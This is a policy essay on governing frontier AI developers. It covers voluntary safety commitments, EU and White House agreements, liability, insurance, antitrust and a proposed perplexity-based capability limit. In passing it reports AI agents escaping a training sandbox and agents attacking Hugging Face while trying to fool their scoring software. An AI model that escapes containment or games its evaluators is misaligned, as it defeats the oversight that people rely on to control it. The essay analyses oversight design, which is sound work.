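The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, were at least public. The 20 companies that eventually signed promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By the end of 2025, 12 of them had published a framework. The other eight included Mistral AI, IBM and China's Zhipu.

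*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would tolerate or named a capability at which it would pause development. The criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not prove a broken promise. But the missing pause points matter, because no one can show that a company has exceeded an intolerable level of risk if the company never defined one.

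An earlier set of promises, made to the White House in 2023, had similarly uneven results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded 16 companies, working only from what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero, though a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero.

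### Access to a market

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It returned four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for people who did not want OpenAI to train models on their data. The demands were specific and easy to meet, and the regulator could check from outside the company whether OpenAI had met them. A demand for better protection against loss of control would be vague and hard to meet, and a regulator could not check compliance from outside.

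The EU uses access to a much larger market as leverage. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that refuses has to convince the Commission another way. By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer had signed.

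Companies can also respond to rules by staying out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU, complaining that the EU's rules were unpredictable, but went on developing them for everyone else. A smaller market that set the same conditions alone would lose more products and have less influence.

### Chips and public contracts

A supplier can attach conditions to chips, as the proposed chip agreement would. The Emirati AI company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms and agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems because it wanted American technology. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, with the US government's support. Exporters could also make safety tests or inspections a condition of supply. An international body could set such conditions only if the exporting governments let it, and the conditions would have little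 effect on a company that buys its chips at home.

Public purchasing depends less on diplomacy. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a voluntary standard for low power use. Most manufacturers soon adopted it, since the change cost them little and they did not want to build one machine for the government and another for everyone else. Governments that buy AI for hospitals and tax offices could likewise accept only models that an independent institute had tested. That would press companies to submit the models they sell for testing, but not the unreleased models they use in their own laboratories.

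### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month later. Regulators and the press were also pressuring the company, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

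Lawsuits are less useful for deterring a catastrophe. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds its assets, the threat of a larger judgment does not deter it further. Victims also have to prove what the developer knew. A testing institute could help them, because a written warning from the institute that the company received before a release would be strong evidence.

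An insurer can act before anything goes wrong, by charging careless clients more or refusing to cover them. American nuclear operators created their own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the industry's mutual insurer considers that body's ratings when setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened its own rules over that period, so insurance was only part of the cause.

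Insurers know much less about AI. In late 2025 some American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. They have few past claims to base prices on, and one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of clients on the same day. Public test results and incident records would help them set prices, and perhaps require safeguards instead of excluding AI.

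### The White House accord

Both major agreements of autumn 2026 relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that boards of directors also have a supervisory role. Altman has since written that the companies also agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety.

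CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the standards as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

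Independent audits could make the accord more than self-policing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells this kind of assurance and would gain from strict rules about who may offer it, but the problem is real. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning more from the energy company for consulting than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. An AI testing institute could oversee AI auditors with far less access than it needs to test models itself. It would accredit the auditors, repeat a sample of their work and withdraw accreditation from those who missed obvious faults.

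### The Paris Declaration

The second agreement came from a meeting in Paris on 9 November. According to the official text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of nine countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did the heads of nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United Kingdom, France and Japan had not joined the Call for Control in September, and the United States and China joined neither agreement.

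The verbs in the declaration differ a good deal in strength.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Promised outright |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use | Promised outright |
| Test results | Signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format | Promised outright |
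| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns | Promised outright |
| Safety standards | Signatories will comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Firm, but only where such standards exist |
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
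| Incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help | A general commitment to reporting, with no specific duty |
| Open models | Developers acknowledge the danger when people remove a model's safeguards | No promise |

The promise on shutdown is the most valuable because it covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not. One such model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The weakest point is outside testing, which the same sentence qualifies a second time with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never allowed outside testing could therefore say that it was following its existing practice. Elsewhere in the declaration, all signatories commit to independent evaluation as part of meeting national standards, and a government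 could make that commitment binding by writing the standard.

Nobody has the job of checking any of this, and the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. Still, a clear public promise can have unintended legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers. Facebook settled such a case over its privacy promises in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the settlement. A developer that falsely claimed to have a shutdown mechanism might face a similar case. It would be almost impossible to bring one over a promise to do something "where appropriate".

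The main developers have made very different choices about what to sign.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
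| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Signing is a poor guide to what a developer will do. Mistral AI signed in Seoul but had published no framework by the end of 2025. Missing signatures still matter for any plan that depends on every frontier developer slowing down together.

### Why developers hold back

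Developers have some good reasons to limit what they share. Competitors can learn from a detailed test report how a model works or how far ahead it is. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's training progress in November, he wrote that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Weights are even more sensitive. An outside body that wants detailed test reports or weights has to show that it can protect them, and AISI's accident in July weakened that case.

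Competition discourages developers from holding back. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox (an isolated computer environment), and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Customers who need a better model will not wait for the most careful company. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for slower progress while continuing to build stronger models (ABC News, *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*, 2026). One would expect this from companies that would accept a limit only if their rivals had to accept it too, though it also looks hypocritical.

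Developers could agree among themselves on a limit, but that might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and customers who prove such an agreement can claim three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). According to the Associated Press, they argued that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

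The subscribers would have some difficulty winning, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to support a claim without evidence that they agreed on it. Companies are also allowed to jointly ask the government for a law. But even a weak case means years of legal costs and demands for internal emails, so a cautious lawyer will advise executives to say less to their competitors. The legal risk would be greatest for the most useful kind of agreement, which sets a shared limit and punishes anyone who exceeds it.

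Governments could remove most of this antitrust risk by setting the limit themselves, because a developer that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anybody. A limit set by an international body would offer weaker protection unless Congress adopted it or exempted companies that follow it, because American courts apply American law.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that companies share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

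They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next. The score comes from averaging over the whole text:

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e*^loss

OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 with GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. For GPT-3.5, this means the average uncertainty about the next fragment of text was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

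Limiting perplexity has one clear advantage over limiting compute, because perplexity partly captures improvements in training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who made this point. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around.

Its main weakness is that much of a model's ability now comes from later training. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks and reward it for good results. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 scored noticeably better than either. A limit set between those scores would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2.

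Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, using his own figures. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but pointed out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief takes an example from his figures in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to this fear, since the agents were trying to fool the software that scored them.

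Such a limit might slow progress by about half. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open models that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their capabilities rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, progress that now takes one year would take almost two. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller, because Ivanov doubts that the result transfers to closed models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else. A year's delay would still be valuable if researchers used it to find better ways of monitoring models.

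### Who could judge the limits

Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Each company currently measures its loss on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. Kaplan's post does raise the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

An outside body could make the scores comparable fairly cheaply. It would write a secret test text and watch the developer run the model on it, without taking a copy of the weights. It would also have to correct for differences in how models divide text into fragments, which it could do by measuring loss per character. Suppose two models predict equally well, with a loss of 0.225 per character. If one reads fragments of four characters on average and the other fragments of three, their losses per fragment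 are 0.90 and about 0.68. If the lowest permitted loss were 0.76 per fragment, only the second model would be in breach.

Cheating would be harder to prevent. Unlike on most tests, a developer would want its model to score badly, which is easy to arrange. It could submit an earlier copy of the model, or leave computer code out of pretraining and train the model on it afterwards. To detect the first trick, inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the model file they tested and check that later training began from the same file. To detect the second, they would need the training records and would have to test the finished model's abilities as well as its loss.

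The judgement about safeguards is the one developers can least be trusted to make alone. Whether people can still monitor a model is a matter of opinion, unlike a measured loss of 0.76, and the company asking to go further could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer. AISI or CAISI could run the measurements, and a panel bound by the EU's rules against company employment could decide whether the evidence on monitoring was good enough. If the White House does give its accord legal force, it could write this arrangement into the law, and the companies would be bound by statute rather than by an agreement among themselves.
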